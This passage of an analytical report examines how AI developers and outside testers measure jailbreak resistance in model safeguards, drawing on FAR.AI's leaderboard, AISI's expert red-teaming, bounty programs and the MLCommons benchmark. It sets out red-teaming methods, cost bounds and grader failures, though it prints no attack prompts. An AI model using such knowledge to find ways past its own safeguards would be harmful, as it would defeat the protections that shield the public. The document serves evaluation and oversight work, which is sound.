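For the models and fields where FAR.AI found no universal attack, it estimated the least an attacker would probably have to spend to find one. It used the rule of three, under which up to about one in 333 attacks could still be universal after 1,000 failures. At that rate, an attacker choosing attacks at random would try about 333 on average before finding one that works. FAR.AI multiplied that number by the cost of testing each attack and got $14,200, which implies about $43 per attack.

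Timm and colleagues describe this as 95% confidence that an attacker would have to spend at least $14,200 if a universal jailbreak exists. That is too strong, because the calculation gives a minimum for the average cost, and a lucky attacker could spend less. If one attack in 333 works, an attacker has a 26% chance of finding one in the first 100 tries, for about $4,300.

The $14,200 figure also seems high for a sensible attacker. A full reliability check takes 103 requests, but the researchers assume that an attacker first tries eight and drops any attack that fails on most of them. Against a strong model, nearly every attack would fail this screen, and the bound should then fall to around $1,100 under the published formula. Yet the report gives $14,200 whether or not the attacker screens, so it is safer to treat the figure as a rough indication of cost.

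The bound can't be used to rank the unbroken models either, because it is the same $14,200 for Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol in all five fields and for Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro in biology.

The biology results need particular caution because the graders missed many successful jailbreaks. FAR.AI's staff labeled 600 answers by hand and found that the graders had missed 24% of the real jailbreaks overall and 33% in biology. With a 24% miss rate, an attack that works on 90% of requests would score about 69%, below the 75% threshold. With a 33% miss rate, even an attack that worked every time would score 67% on average.

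The real problem is probably smaller. The biology figure comes from 60 successful answers and could plausibly be as low as 23%. The graders may also miss fewer answers from the strongest attacks, since they recognized ten universal biology jailbreaks for Grok 4.3. FAR.AI acknowledges that the test may have undercounted jailbreaks but argues that this doesn't affect the comparison between models. That is reasonable given the size of the gap, but the possible undercount does weaken the finding of zero in biology.

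### When fixed attacks and experts disagree

FAR.AI's 1,500 attacks produced no universal jailbreak for GPT-5.5, which AISI had broken in six hours. Both results can be correct, because AISI's experts could adapt to each refusal, while FAR.AI used fixed attacks. FAR.AI left out methods that search for a weakness by repeatedly querying the target, because running them across so many attacks and requests would have been too expensive.

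FAR.AI and AISI also ran different tests. FAR.AI tested GPT-5.5 in the week of June 29, after OpenAI had updated the safeguards that AISI broke. FAR.AI sent chat messages, sometimes with scripted follow-ups, while AISI's test included long tasks with tools. The updates may have worked, or FAR.AI's attacks may have been too weak to expose the remaining flaws.

The system card for Fable 5 allows a cleaner comparison. An unnamed outside partner sent the model harmful cyber requests, both alone and with 30 public jailbreaks, and the model complied with none of them. AISI tested the same launch version of the safeguards and got the model to answer single cyber questions within a few hours. The requests may have differed, but the most likely explanation for the different results is that AISI developed a new attack, while the partner used public ones.

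So passing a fixed set of attacks is weak evidence that a safeguard will stop an expert, but failing is strong evidence of a problem, because anyone with the same tools could succeed. Timm and colleagues likewise call their own test a minimal standard. The 500 expert-composed attacks are also a fixed set, since the red-teamer wrote them in advance and didn't tailor them to any model. They worked best against the same models and fields as the random attacks, which suggests that they exploited the same weaknesses more efficiently.

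Academic research has had the same problem. In 2025, researchers found that many published jailbreak defenses failed when outsiders used stronger attacks that adapted to the defense.

Fixed attacks have an important advantage: a tester can run them again on the next model. This let FAR.AI find that Grok 4.5 no longer had Grok 4.3's biology weaknesses but was no better in the other four fields. Expert teams, however, learn from every test, so a change in their results may reflect their own progress as much as the developer's.

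### How expert effort has changed

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) found universal jailbreaks in every system it had tested, according to its *Frontier AI Trends Report*, which covers models released up to October 2025. Jailbroken systems gave prohibited information almost as accurately as a similar model without safeguards would have. This record gives reason to doubt any claim that a safeguard has no universal jailbreak, at least when the attackers are experts with AISI's resources.

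Some systems now take more effort to jailbreak. Davies described two tests on biological misuse, and the later one took about 40 times as much effort as the earlier one and required a new universal jailbreak. This supports the general claim that developers have improved their best safeguards, but it doesn't confirm any particular company's claim, because AISI doesn't name the two models.

AISI found much less progress at some companies and in fields other than biology. More capable models also weren't reliably harder to jailbreak. In data from a public attack competition, differences in capability explained only about 10% of the variation in robustness. AISI attributes strong safeguards mainly to the effort a company puts into them. That fits FAR.AI's results, in which the two most robust models came from companies that had spent more than a year building layered defenses.

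GPT-5.5 took six hours to jailbreak in 2026, but that test covered cyber requests, which AISI had found less well defended than biology requests. The result is therefore weak evidence that the earlier trend of progress stalled.

### Which models get tested

Most claims in this record are from Anthropic and OpenAI, partly because they publish more of them. Both companies invited AISI to test their safeguards and published unflattering results in their own system cards. A company that makes no specific claims and invites nobody can't appear in a table of contradicted claims, however weak its safeguards are. FAR.AI's leaderboard partly corrects for this because it didn't depend on an invitation. Models from Google and xAI did worst on it.

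Successful attacks are also more likely to be made public than failed ones. Suppose 50 people each spend a week attacking a new model, and two succeed and announce it. Readers hear only about those two and may conclude that the model is easy to break, even though the other 48 failed. AISI and FAR.AI also report what they couldn't do, which makes their results more useful than scattered announcements.

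Some successful attacks also stay hidden. Criminals have no reason to announce theirs, and Amazon never published its report on Fable 5. Even a publicly announced jailbreak may not show whether a developer's claim held up. VPNCentral's *Anthropic Disputes Claude Fable 5 Jailbreak Claims After Pliny Posts Alleged Bypass* reports that, in the dispute over the hacker's jailbreak, Anthropic said it had no evidence of anyone bypassing its strongest safeguards to get genuinely dangerous content. Without an agreed criterion for success, that episode can't count as either a contradiction of Anthropic's claims or a failed attack.

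Outside tests make safeguards look better than they are overall because they focus on the subjects developers defend most. Testers and developers both concentrate on weapons and hacking, where a failure would do the most harm. AISI's results outside biology suggest that a model that resists every biology attack in a test may still quickly comply when someone asks for help with fraud.

However, the products may have been stronger than the test results suggest, because AISI broke versions of GPT-5.5 and, reportedly, GPT-5.6 that OpenAI changed before customers got them. None of the tests in the table covers GPT-6 Astra or Gemini 4, and a good or bad result for an earlier model is only a rough guide to its successor. FAR.AI plans to update its leaderboard with each major release, which would show whether new models resist common attacks but not how long they would hold out against experts.

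## How can conflicts of interest affect the result?

A developer testing its own safeguard wants to know how strong the safeguard is, but it also benefits when others believe it is strong. This conflict of interest can bias the public record even if every published sentence is true, because the developer makes most of the decisions about what to test and report.

### Choices that don't require dishonesty

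A red team usually starts with the attacks it knows, and the company's engineers have had the most time to block those. A test built on well-known jailbreaks is easy to run and sounds thorough, but it tends to produce a low success rate. An outside partner got such a result when it tried 30 public jailbreaks on Claude Fable 5.

The developer also decides when to stop testing. When testers find a jailbreak, the engineers fix it and testing continues. The developer can stop after a round in which testers find nothing and publish that result, so the published round is likely to be one that went well.

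The developer can also choose which version to test, as Anthropic did with its strict prototype in 2025, and what counts as a successful attack. If it settles on that criterion only after seeing the attacks, it can pick one under which they all failed, perhaps sincerely believing that it is the most sensible choice.

*Evidence Acquisition and Voluntary Disclosure* (Shishkin, 2023) analyzes a seller who designs their own quality test and can pretend it produced no evidence. When tests often produce no evidence, the seller does best with a pass/fail test, which reveals only whether quality is above some threshold. "No universal jailbreak" is a pass/fail result, so readers can't tell from it whether the best attack got answers to one question or seven. Developers may also use this format because a pass is easier to explain than a distribution of scores.

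Finally, the developer decides which results to publish. Drug companies have similar freedom. Medical Xpress' *Industry funding biases drug trial studies in favor of sponsors' products* (2017) lists ways a sponsor can influence a study, from the framing of the question to the "spin" in the conclusions. *Persuasion Bias in Science* (2023) models how a researcher can bias a trial by choosing the subjects, who gets the treatment, or which results to report. Choosing the attackers in a jailbreak test has much the same effect as choosing the subjects in a drug trial.

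A developer benefits when its own tests find no serious jailbreak. If they find one just before launch, the company has to delay the model, add a stricter classifier that annoys customers, or launch with a known weakness. A clean result avoids that choice and gives sales staff something to show cautious businesses. It can also make weaker-looking safeguards attractive. Anthropic advertised a large drop in blocked requests for Fable 5.2, which would sound alarming without the accompanying claim about robustness.

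### Five campaigns and one clean report

Suppose a weak safeguard has a 30% chance of surviving any one test campaign. If the developer runs five independent campaigns, the chance that the safeguard survives at least one is 1 − 0.7^5, or about 83%. If the developer publishes a campaign that the safeguard survived whenever it has one, readers will usually see a favorable result even though the safeguard is weak.

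The table uses Bayes' rule to show how little the reader learns if a strong safeguard survives each campaign 90% of the time and the reader starts out thinking the safeguard is equally likely to be weak or strong.

| What the developer did | What the reader learns | Probability that the safeguard is weak |
|---|---|---|
| Ran one campaign and would have published any result | It was clean | 25% |
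| Ran five and published only a clean one | At least one of the five was clean | 45% |
| Ran five and published all of them | All five were clean | 0.4% |
| Ran five and published all of them | Only one was clean | 99.9% |

The published sentence about the clean campaign could be identical in all four cases. In the second case, it lowers a reader's probability that the safeguard is weak only from 50% to 45%, because nearly every strong safeguard and most weak ones would produce at least one clean campaign out of five. With two campaigns the figure would be 34%, and with ten it would be 49%. A reader who doesn't know how many campaigns were run can't tell which figure applies.

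The 83% figure applies if the campaigns are independent. If all five teams use similar methods, their campaigns will tend to succeed or fail together, and the developer will have less varied results to choose from. If the five campaigns always agree, the chance of having a clean one to publish is back to 30%.

The same arithmetic applies to successive campaigns. Suppose the developer repairs each weakness that its testers find, but each repair blocks only that attack and leaves the safeguard as weak as before. The developer will need 3.3 rounds on average to get a clean one, and has a 97% chance of getting one within ten. Responsible developers should find and fix weaknesses, and good repairs make the safeguard stronger. But a report of the final round is much more informative if readers know how many rounds came before it and whether jailbreaks became harder to find.

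### Should readers treat silence as bad news?

Economists have a well-known argument that sellers can't gain by hiding bad news. *The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality* (Grossman, 1981) illustrates it with a box that can hold up to 100 apples. The seller knows how many are inside and can be vague about the number, but isn't allowed to lie. If the seller labels the box "at least six apples", a sensible buyer concludes that there are exactly six, because a seller with seven would have written "at least seven" and charged more. If there is no label, the buyer assumes the box is empty. The seller therefore does best by printing the exact number.

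*Good News and Bad News* (Milgrom, 1981) reaches the same result for a salesman who can reveal or conceal each of several pieces of data about a product. Buyers assume that anything he conceals is unfavorable, so he reveals everything.

By this argument, a developer whose safeguard withstood expert jailbreak attempts for 200 hours would publish that result. A developer at 150 hours would then have to publish its own, or customers would group it with the weaker companies that had stayed silent. The same pressure would reach the developer at 100 hours, and so on down, until only the worst had nothing to gain by publishing. Customers' suspicion would be enough to reveal every result, so no law would be necessary.

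In practice, the argument fails for several reasons, most importantly because outsiders don't know which tests a developer ran. In Grossman's model, by contrast, buyers know that the seller has counted the apples. Milgrom acknowledges that his model in effect lets buyers verify the statement "I have reported everything I know." He suggests that one could drop this assumption by making the number of pieces of data uncertain, but doesn't explore that case.

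Suppose that half of all safeguards are weak, and that only 50 of 100 developers have run a certain demanding test. Of those 50, 25 pass and publish, and 25 fail and stay silent. The 50 that never ran the test are also silent, and 25 of them have weak safeguards. So 50 of the 75 silent developers, or 67%, have weak safeguards. If everyone knew that all 100 had run the test, silence would always mean a weak safeguard. When outsiders don't know who ran the test, silence still suggests a weak safeguard, but less strongly than a published failure would, so a developer that fails would rather stay silent than publish.

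Milgrom also considers a buyer who can absorb only a few pieces of data. The salesman then reports the most favorable ones, and the buyer assumes that the rest are no better than the worst of those reported. A reader could treat a system card the same way. If a developer ran ten tests and had space for three, the reader should assume that the other seven went no better than the worst of the three. But a reader who doesn't know whether there were three tests or 30 can't tell how much the developer left out.

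The argument is also weaker when a claim is vague. Grossman limits it to statements that a third party could check cheaply after the sale, such as the weight of a diamond. His counterexample is a doctor's claim to be the best ulcer specialist in the world, which is hard to verify because "best" is undefined. OpenAI's description of GPT-5.6's safeguards as its "most robust yet" is hard to verify for the same reason.

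Grossman suggests a warranty for products whose quality is hard to describe. Car buyers can't judge the quality of construction, but they can tell when the car breaks down, and they become suspicious of a seller that refuses to cover breakdowns. A standing bounty works partly like a warranty, since the developer loses money when someone breaks the safeguard. But it is a much weaker signal, because the developer often decides whether the safeguard was broken, the payment goes to the attacker instead of an injured customer, and a criminal who finds a jailbreak may never claim the bounty.

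Finally, real readers may not be suspicious enough. *The Selective Disclosure of Evidence* (Farina, Fréchette and colleagues, 2024) reports a laboratory experiment in which informed senders chose which verifiable evidence to show to receivers. The distortion often came mainly from selecting favorable evidence, rather than from withholding evidence altogether. Some receivers partly neglected this selection, and a minority of senders revealed more than the theory predicts. Receivers in such an experiment know the rules. Someone skimming a company's launch announcement has less reason to think about missing tests, so the neglect could easily be worse there.

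### How privacy changes what a company tests

Secrecy can affect how a developer tests a safeguard as well as what it reports. *Covert learning and disclosure* (Escudé, 2026) studies a sender that privately chooses how to investigate and can make only certain claims about what it finds. In a version of the paper's opening example adapted to safeguards, 12 of 48 similar safeguards are strong. Customers buy a little if they think a safeguard has at least a 40% chance of being strong, and three times as much if they think the chance is at least 80%.

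If customers could watch the testing, the developer would choose a test that all 12 strong safeguards pass but only three of the 36 weak ones do. A safeguard that passed would then have an 80% chance of being strong, which is enough for large sales. But suppose customers can't see the test, and the developer can prove only that its safeguard has at least a 50% chance of being strong. It can then switch to an easier test that all 12 strong safeguards and 12 of the weak ones pass. This lets it make the same claim more often, and nobody can detect the switch.

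Sensible customers expect this, so they treat the claim as meaning exactly 50% and buy only a little. If a small sale counts as one unit and a large sale as three, the developer earns 45 units from the 48 safeguards when testing is public. When testing is private, it earns 24, or 40 if it can also prove a 90% chance of strength, because it would then use a stricter test. So a developer with skeptical customers can gain by making its claims easier to check. It has much less reason to do so if customers take the claims at face value, as some of the receivers in the laboratory experiment partly did.

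Having developers test entirely in public could backfire by leading them to stop testing sooner. Herresthal (2022) shows how in *Hidden Testing and Selective Disclosure of Evidence*. In her model, a company and a regulator agree on what to do with a product that is definitely safe or definitely unsafe, but the regulator requires more evidence of safety to leave the product on sale. When testing is public, the company may stop as soon as the regulator is satisfied, because another inconclusive test could get the product withdrawn. When testing is private, the company keeps testing and reveals what it found if the danger is serious enough to worry the company too.

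If the regulator initially favors keeping the product and its standards are far from the company's, both do better when the company tests in private. If their standards are close, the company would have tested just as thoroughly in public, and private testing only helps it hide results from the regulator.

This is a serious argument against forcing developers to publish every in-house attempt, since a red team that expects its worst finding to make headlines may search less thoroughly. But the model differs from jailbreak testing in an important way, because a company in the model can disclose only all or none of its findings, whereas a developer can publish three tests out of eight. Openness also does harm in the model because the company can stop testing early, so requiring a minimum amount of testing could reduce that harm.

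### Evidence from drug trials

Medicine has the largest body of evidence on what happens when companies pay for tests of their own products. The 2017 Cochrane review *Industry sponsorship and research outcome* combined 75 papers that each compared industry-sponsored studies of drugs or medical devices with studies that had other funding.

Sponsored studies were 1.27 times as likely as other studies to find that the product worked (95% confidence interval 1.17 to 1.37). If 50 of every 100 other studies were favorable, about 64 of every 100 sponsored ones would be. Sponsored studies were also 1.34 times as likely to reach a favorable overall conclusion, and their conclusions matched their results less often. The data on harmful side effects came from only four papers and were too imprecise to show whether sponsorship made a difference.

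The reviewers didn't find more of the usual signs of a badly run study in the sponsored studies. The sponsored studies did better on blinding, which means keeping people from knowing who got which treatment. The reviewers concluded that industry bias exists but that standard quality checks don't detect it.

Lisa Bero, who co-wrote the review, told Medical Xpress that it provided "definitive evidence" of bias. That is stronger than the review's ratings, which were moderate for the evidence on favorable results and low for the evidence on favorable conclusions. The comparison is also observational. Companies may prefer to fund trials of products that already look promising, which would raise their success rate without any bias in the trials.

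The direction of the effect probably carries over to jailbreak tests, because AI developers have the same kinds of choices as drug sponsors and a similar stake in the outcome. The figure of 1.27 doesn't carry over, and estimating an equivalent would require many sponsored and unsponsored tests of comparable safeguards under similar criteria. The few outside tests so far differ too much from the developers' own. The finding about quality checks may be the most useful one for AI, because a developer could fully describe its access, budget and grading and still have chosen a test that its safeguard was likely to pass.

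### Evidence from pollution audits

Hiring an outside tester doesn't remove the conflict if the developer picks and pays that tester. The best evidence comes from Gujarat, India, where large polluting plants must submit an annual audit by an outside firm. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) reports a two-year randomized experiment on 473 plants, conducted with the state regulator.

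Under the ordinary system, each plant chose and paid its own auditor. Auditors needed technical qualifications and a certificate from the regulator, which they could lose for false reports, and they could audit a plant for at most three years in a row. But plants paid about 24,000 rupees (roughly $480) for an audit, while Duflo and colleagues estimated that a proper one at a typical textile plant cost about 40,000. Some auditors presumably weren't taking all the measurements.

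To check the audits' accuracy, the researchers sent independent technicians to repeat the readings. Auditors had reported 7% of the plants as over the legal limit for airborne particles, but the technicians found 59% over it. The auditors also reported 73% of readings just below the limit, compared with 19% for the technicians. Across all pollutants, 29% of the audit readings falsely showed compliance.

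About half of the plants were in a reformed system with four changes:

- The researchers assigned auditors to plants at random.
- Auditors received a fixed fee of 45,000 rupees from a central fund, enough to cover the work.
- Technicians rechecked a random 20% of the readings.
- In the second year, more accurate auditors earned more.

False reports of compliance fell by about 80%. The plants then cut their pollution by 0.21 standard deviations, with the dirtiest plants cutting the most, presumably because they expected the regulator to learn how much they really polluted.

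In Gujarat, some audit firms worked under both the existing and the reformed systems at once, and they reported higher pollution under the reformed one. The change in incentives made these firms considerably more honest, even though psychologists have argued that auditors can't stay impartial once they are deeply involved with a client. It didn't end false reporting, however.

The experiment can't show which of the four changes had the largest effect, because the researchers introduced them together. Duflo and colleagues also warn that the results may not apply to other industries or countries.

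As in Gujarat's ordinary audit system, the AI developer chooses the tester, pays it and receives the report. But the amount of corruption in Gujarat is a poor guide to how AI testers behave, because the audits there were cheap, routine paperwork that the regulator mostly ignored, whereas a security firm that invented a jailbreak result would risk the reputation that brings in much of its business.

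The solution is also harder to copy in red teaming, because the repeat readings are hard to reproduce. A technician can measure a chimney ten days after the auditor and expect a similar reading. If a second red team breaks a safeguard that the first team couldn't, the first team may have been lenient, or the second may have had a better idea. A closer equivalent to the repeat readings would be to plant a known weakness and check whether testers report it. Random assignment and a central fund would be easier to adopt, but a developer has little reason to give up its choice of tester voluntarily, so what the law requires of auditors will matter.

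### Why a developer might report honestly

A developer that exaggerates its model's robustness risks being exposed, because outsiders can attack the product as soon as it goes on sale. A break soon after a confident announcement would embarrass the company, which may even have to withdraw the model for a time, as Anthropic did with Fable 5. A company that expects such attacks has good reason to find weaknesses before outsiders do and to describe its safeguards cautiously.

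A developer that overestimates its safeguards suffers all the consequences if someone later breaks them, so it should want its red team to try hard. It has less reason to disclose a weakness the team finds, particularly one that outsiders are unlikely to discover themselves. The threat of exposure is also weaker when a claim has no clear criterion for judging whether it is false.

An in-house team can see the classifier's scores, work on a model for months before launch, and try an attack on many versions to learn which layer stopped it. Discounting in-house work entirely would mean losing some of the best evidence available. The conflict of interest is a reason to ask how many campaigns the team ran and what rules it set in advance, so that readers can make better use of its findings.

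Developers have also published unfavorable findings in their system cards, including AISI's break of GPT-5.5's safeguards and the universal jailbreaks found in Anthropic's own bounties. However, publishing some bad results does a developer little harm. For example, the high success rate of Anthropic's in-house attacks on Claude Opus 4.8 made the newer Fable 5 look better by comparison. The GPT-5.5 result is stronger evidence of candor because it concerned a product that OpenAI was about to sell. Even so, readers can't tell from a few published failures whether a company left others out.

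### The interests of outside testers

How testers are paid affects how hard they try. A contractor on a fixed fee earns the same however hard it works, and it may avoid annoying the client if it hopes for another contract. A contractor paid by the hour has a reason to keep going. Bounty hunters earn nothing unless they succeed, so they have no motive to go easy on the developer, but they quit when the prize looks out of reach. If an expert thinks a month's work has a 1% chance of winning $35,000, the top bounty in Anthropic's 2026 test, the expected reward is $350. A bounty may therefore end without a jailbreak because the people most able to find one had better-paid work.

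Bounty hunters are also tempted to overstate what they found, since a "universal" jailbreak pays more than a partial one. Some review by the developer is therefore reasonable, although the developer is tempted to understate the findings.

A confidentiality agreement can bias the record even if every tester is scrupulous. Suppose five contractors each write an honest report and the developer decides which ones to release. As in the example of the five campaigns, there is an 83% chance that a weak safeguard yields at least one clean report. The contractor's name makes the published report look more independent, even though the developer chose which report to publish. There are good reasons to keep working attacks secret, but they don't justify concealing that a test took place.

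Testers who need special access also have reason to be cautious, because a developer can decide not to invite an organization that embarrassed it. Without early access, that organization can test only models that are already on sale. The record so far is mildly reassuring, as two testers have been willing to give developers bad news. OpenAI reportedly gave AISI early access to GPT-5.6 even after AISI broke GPT-5.5's safeguards, and Trajectory Labs reported its candidate breaks of Fable 5.1 to Anthropic while working as a contractor. However, a government institute may be hard to replace, and smaller firms may feel less sure of keeping their access.

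Security companies that test models uninvited often have the opposite bias, because alarming results help sell their products. Four days after Anthropic took Fable 5 offline, Hall (2026) said in *One Jailbreak Made Headlines. We Already Had 11* that 11 jailbreaks from a private catalog had worked on the model on its first day. Hall was writing for 0DIN, which runs a bounty program for AI weaknesses and sells a scanner that companies can use to test their own systems. The post advertises the scanner.

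Hall doesn't describe the jailbreaks, which is sensible because publishing them would help criminals. But the post also omits what counted as "working", which requests 0DIN used, and how many jailbreaks the catalog contains. Eleven successes out of 200 would be very different from 11 out of 20,000. Without these details, outsiders can't check this claim, just as they can't check a developer's claim that nobody broke its safeguards. The claim is also consistent with FAR.AI's failure to find a universal jailbreak for Fable 5, because each of the 11 might have worked on only one kind of request.

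The post also reports that 130 catalog jailbreaks worked on Claude Opus 4.7 and 91 on Opus 4.8, and Hall credits Anthropic with steady improvement. This conclusion is somewhat more believable because it is unexpectedly generous for a company that sells protection against jailbreaks. But Hall writes both that 0DIN completed its run on Fable 5 and that the shutdown cut the testing short. If the run was incomplete, the drop from 91 to 11 overstates the improvement. And if Anthropic had already learned of some catalog jailbreaks through 0DIN's disclosure program, part of the drop may reflect fixes for those particular attacks rather than better resistance to new ones.

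## What would a developer have to publish to make the claim checkable?

A developer could publish nearly everything a reader needs to judge a jailbreak test without giving away a working attack. There are good reasons to keep secret the exact prompts, templates and software that would let someone else repeat an attack. But most of those reasons don't apply to the design of the test, which includes who attacked which version, for how long, and what counted as success.

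### Are the reasons for secrecy good ones?

Criminals could copy a published attack before the developer fixes the weakness. Even after the developer blocks the published prompt, the technique behind it can still work. For FAR.AI's leaderboard, Timm and colleagues adapted public jailbreaks instead of copying them, because they expected companies to have blocked the exact wording. Many of the adapted versions still worked on Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro.

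Even failed attacks can be dangerous to publish. None of the 500 attacks that FAR.AI's expert composed was universal for Claude Fable 5, but 385 of them were universal for Grok 4.5 in at least one field. If Anthropic published every attack its classifiers stopped, criminals could try them on other companies' models.

Publishing attacks can also spoil a test, because developers can train their models to resist those particular attacks and score better without becoming more robust. Maple, Yucel and colleagues (2026), in *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0*, give this as one reason for keeping their attacks private. (MLCommons is an industry consortium that develops AI benchmarks.) The argument is convincing for outside testers, who need attacks the developer hasn't prepared for. It is much weaker for a developer's own attacks, since the developer can tune its safeguards to them whether or not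 it publishes them. Rivals could tune their safeguards to the published attacks too, but that wouldn't make the original result less accurate.

The forbidden questions are sensitive because a good list of questions about building a weapon could show a beginner which steps matter. This is a reason to withhold the full list, but a developer can still publish the number of questions, the topics they covered, and a sample with the dangerous details removed. Timm and colleagues redacted a biology request this way, replacing the names of the bacteria with placeholders.

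Finally, the UK AI Security Institute's *Principles for safeguard evaluation* (2025) accepts that some facts about safeguards are commercially sensitive and that not everyone involved needs to see them. A competitor would probably like to have Anthropic's classifier training data or its automated attacking program, but it would gain very little from knowing how many people attacked the classifier or what pass mark they had to reach. Cunningham and colleagues even published the weights that Anthropic's production system gives to its two safeguard scores, which a competitor would find more useful than most of the facts missing from robustness claims.

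A company may also want to hide a result because it is embarrassing, but that has nothing to do with security.

### A test with a public design and private attacks

The MLCommons benchmark, published in October 2026, shows that testers can separate a test's design from the attack recipe. Maple and colleagues sent 264 harmful requests to eight open-weight models, which anyone can download, both as written and after rewriting them with known jailbreaks. The share of unsafe answers rose from 11.08% to 18.65% with the jailbreaks.

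MLCommons names the models, publishes the grading rubric and the grader's error rates, and reports results for broad categories of attack. It withholds the individual attacks, the rewritten prompts, the code and the grader's settings, but keeps the full records for authorized auditors and trusted researchers. One of its member organizations has already reviewed how the attacks were built.

The public part is detailed enough to reveal a flaw in the test. Maple and colleagues disclose that one of the eight models had helped generate the prompts for one of the 11 attacks they analyzed. Those prompts may suit that model unusually well, which could make it look weaker than it is. A reader can calculate the largest possible effect without knowing what the attack was. The effect is largest if the attack worked every time. In that case, if the model gave unsafe answers to a share *R* of all attacked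 requests, removing the attack would lower that share by (1 − *R*)/10. For a model with an *R* of 40%, that is six percentage points.

The researchers had also used the same model to choose the strongest settings for their attacks. That could have affected more than one attack, so the six-point limit doesn't cover it. A reader can see this too, because the design is public.

MLCommons is stricter about results for a single model on a single type of harm, such as weapons. Its rule is that results this sensitive should come with a margin of error. It withheld all of these results because its grader wasn't accurate enough to provide a meaningful margin. A developer's announcement that nobody could jailbreak its model's biology safeguards is the same kind of result. By MLCommons's rule, it should include a margin of error, and Anthropic's jailbreak results for Fable 5 had none.

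### Eleven things to publish

The table lists what a developer could disclose about a test, what each item would let an outsider check, and what it might give an attacker.

| Item | What an outsider could check | What an attacker could learn |
|---|---|---|
| Version identifier for the model and its safeguards | Whether the test covered the product now on sale | Almost nothing |
| Access given to the testers | Whether real attackers can do things the testers couldn't, such as automate their attempts | Which ways of using the product had less testing |
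| Broad families of attack | Whether the testers left out a well-known kind | Which kinds they didn't try |
| Hours and attempts | How much effort the safeguard withstood | Roughly how much effort a break might take |
| Testers' skill | Whether the testers resemble the attackers the claim is about | Almost nothing |
| Success criterion | Whether a new attack would count as a counterexample | Which partial answers the developer doesn't count |
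| Grader's error rate | How many successes the grader may have missed | Very little if the grader's settings stay private |
| All campaigns run | Whether the published campaign went unusually well | That earlier versions had weaknesses |
| Partial successes | How close the testers came | That a promising attack exists, but not how it works |
| Results on a weaker control system | Whether these testers can break anything | That the control is weak, which matters if it is still on sale |
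| Changes since the test | Whether the result still applies | Where the developer may have loosened the safeguard |

The families of attack are the riskiest item to publish, because a complete list also shows attackers what is missing from it. MLCommons sorts jailbreaks into eight categories and 17 narrower mechanisms, and says that it used at least one attack from every category but not from every mechanism. It doesn't say which mechanisms it left out, so readers learn that the test was fairly broad without attackers getting a list of gaps.

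A weakness in an older system that is still being sold is also worth hiding until the developer fixes it. A developer could report the control result without naming the control, but readers would then have to trust that the control was a reasonable choice.

The control result is probably the most valuable of the 11 items, since it helps readers estimate how likely the test was to find a jailbreak if one existed, even if they know little about the testers. Many developers could produce one with little extra work by giving the same people a few days with last year's safeguard.

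The developer should report the grader's rates of missed jailbreaks and false alarms separately, and say which models' answers it used to measure them. FAR.AI's grader missed 23.6% of real jailbreaks, but all 246 real jailbreaks behind that figure came from Grok 4.3 or Gemini 3.1 Pro. FAR.AI's staff also checked 200 answers from Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5 and confirmed no jailbreaks. Since the grader had no real jailbreaks to miss on those two models, its miss rate on strong models, where it matters most, is unknown.

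The 23.6% also depends on how FAR.AI checked its own labels. The first comparison with human labels gave a miss rate of 28.5%. Reviewers then rechecked the 84 answers on which the grader and the human labels disagreed, without seeing the earlier verdicts, and sided with the grader on 18. They didn't recheck answers on which the two had agreed, so they couldn't find cases where both were wrong, and the true miss rate could be higher. Readers know this only because Timm and colleagues published the counts from both rounds.

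Outsiders who know the version, the access and the success criterion listed in the table can test the claim themselves by looking for a counterexample. They have to take other items, such as the hours and the number of campaigns, on trust unless someone inspects the developer's records. Publishing these figures is still worthwhile because it gives insiders something specific to contradict, which a claim to have tested "extensively" does not. If a developer writes that it ran three campaigns when it ran eight, any contractor or former employee who worked on the other five knows the statement is false.

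### Results with and without safeguards

FAR.AI's *Mind the Mitigation Gap* (2025) argues that developers should report how dangerous a model is before and after they add safeguards. Suppose testers get a guarded model to complete 5% of a set of hacking tasks. If the same model completes 90% of them with its safeguards off, the safeguards blocked nearly all of what it could do. If it completes only 6%, the model mostly lacks the skill, so the test provides almost no evidence about the safeguards, which might fail badly on a more capable model.

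FAR.AI illustrated the difference with models from that period. OpenAI's GPT-4o and o1 scored 70–75% on a test of chemistry knowledge relevant to weapons. When the researchers turned the questions into openly dangerous requests, GPT-4o complied with 50% of them and o1 with fewer than 15%. FAR.AI used the knowledge test as a stand-in for testing the models without safeguards, which it couldn't access. Outsiders usually lack that access to closed models, so the developer has to supply the figure or give someone access.

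MLCommons instead keeps the safeguards the same and compares ordinary requests with jailbreak attempts. The difference, which it calls the Resilience Gap, was 7.57 percentage points across all eight models. A small gap can be misleading, because a model that gives unsafe answers 40% of the time with or without a jailbreak has a gap of zero. Three of the five larger models gave fewer unsafe answers under attack. Maple and colleagues suggest that these models may be robust, may have failed to understand the rewritten requests, or may refuse anything that looks like a jailbreak. Grader errors could also explain the result.

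A developer could avoid most of this confusion by publishing the success rates of direct requests and jailbreak attempts, each with the safeguards on and off. For example, direct requests might succeed 88% of the time and jailbreaks 90% with the safeguards off, compared with 1% and 5% with them on. A reader would then know that the model can do the tasks, that the jailbreaks don't ruin its answers, and that the safeguards stop most attempts. Criminals could learn from the unguarded model's figures how capable it is, but developers already advertise their models' capabilities.

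### Existing reporting standards

The AI Security Institute's principles are the closest thing to a standard for safeguard tests. They come with a template of questions for developers to answer, and divide the work into five steps:

1. State what the safeguards must achieve, against which attackers, and under what assumptions.
2. List the safeguards, including those that keep certain people off the system and those that maintain protection over time.
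3. Gather evidence, such as red-teaming results, and have third parties either produce some of it or assess it.
4. Plan to test again regularly, because new jailbreaks will appear.
5. Explain why the evidence and the plan are sufficient.

The first step is to state what the safeguards must prevent, which would improve most of the claims discussed so far. A usage policy may say that customers must not use a model for cyberattacks. The AI Security Institute wants developers to turn such a rule into a requirement that the safeguards prevent those attacks. No safeguard could prevent every cyberattack, so the developer also has to say which attackers it has in mind. A test can check, for example, whether the safeguards prevent cyberattacks by amateurs with a week to spare.

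The principles are less demanding about public disclosure. They recommend that developers share the final justification with relevant third parties, and suggest that companies might also post redacted versions. In May 2025, the institute followed up with *Making safeguard evaluations actionable*, which presents an example safety case, a structured argument that a system is safe enough for a particular use.

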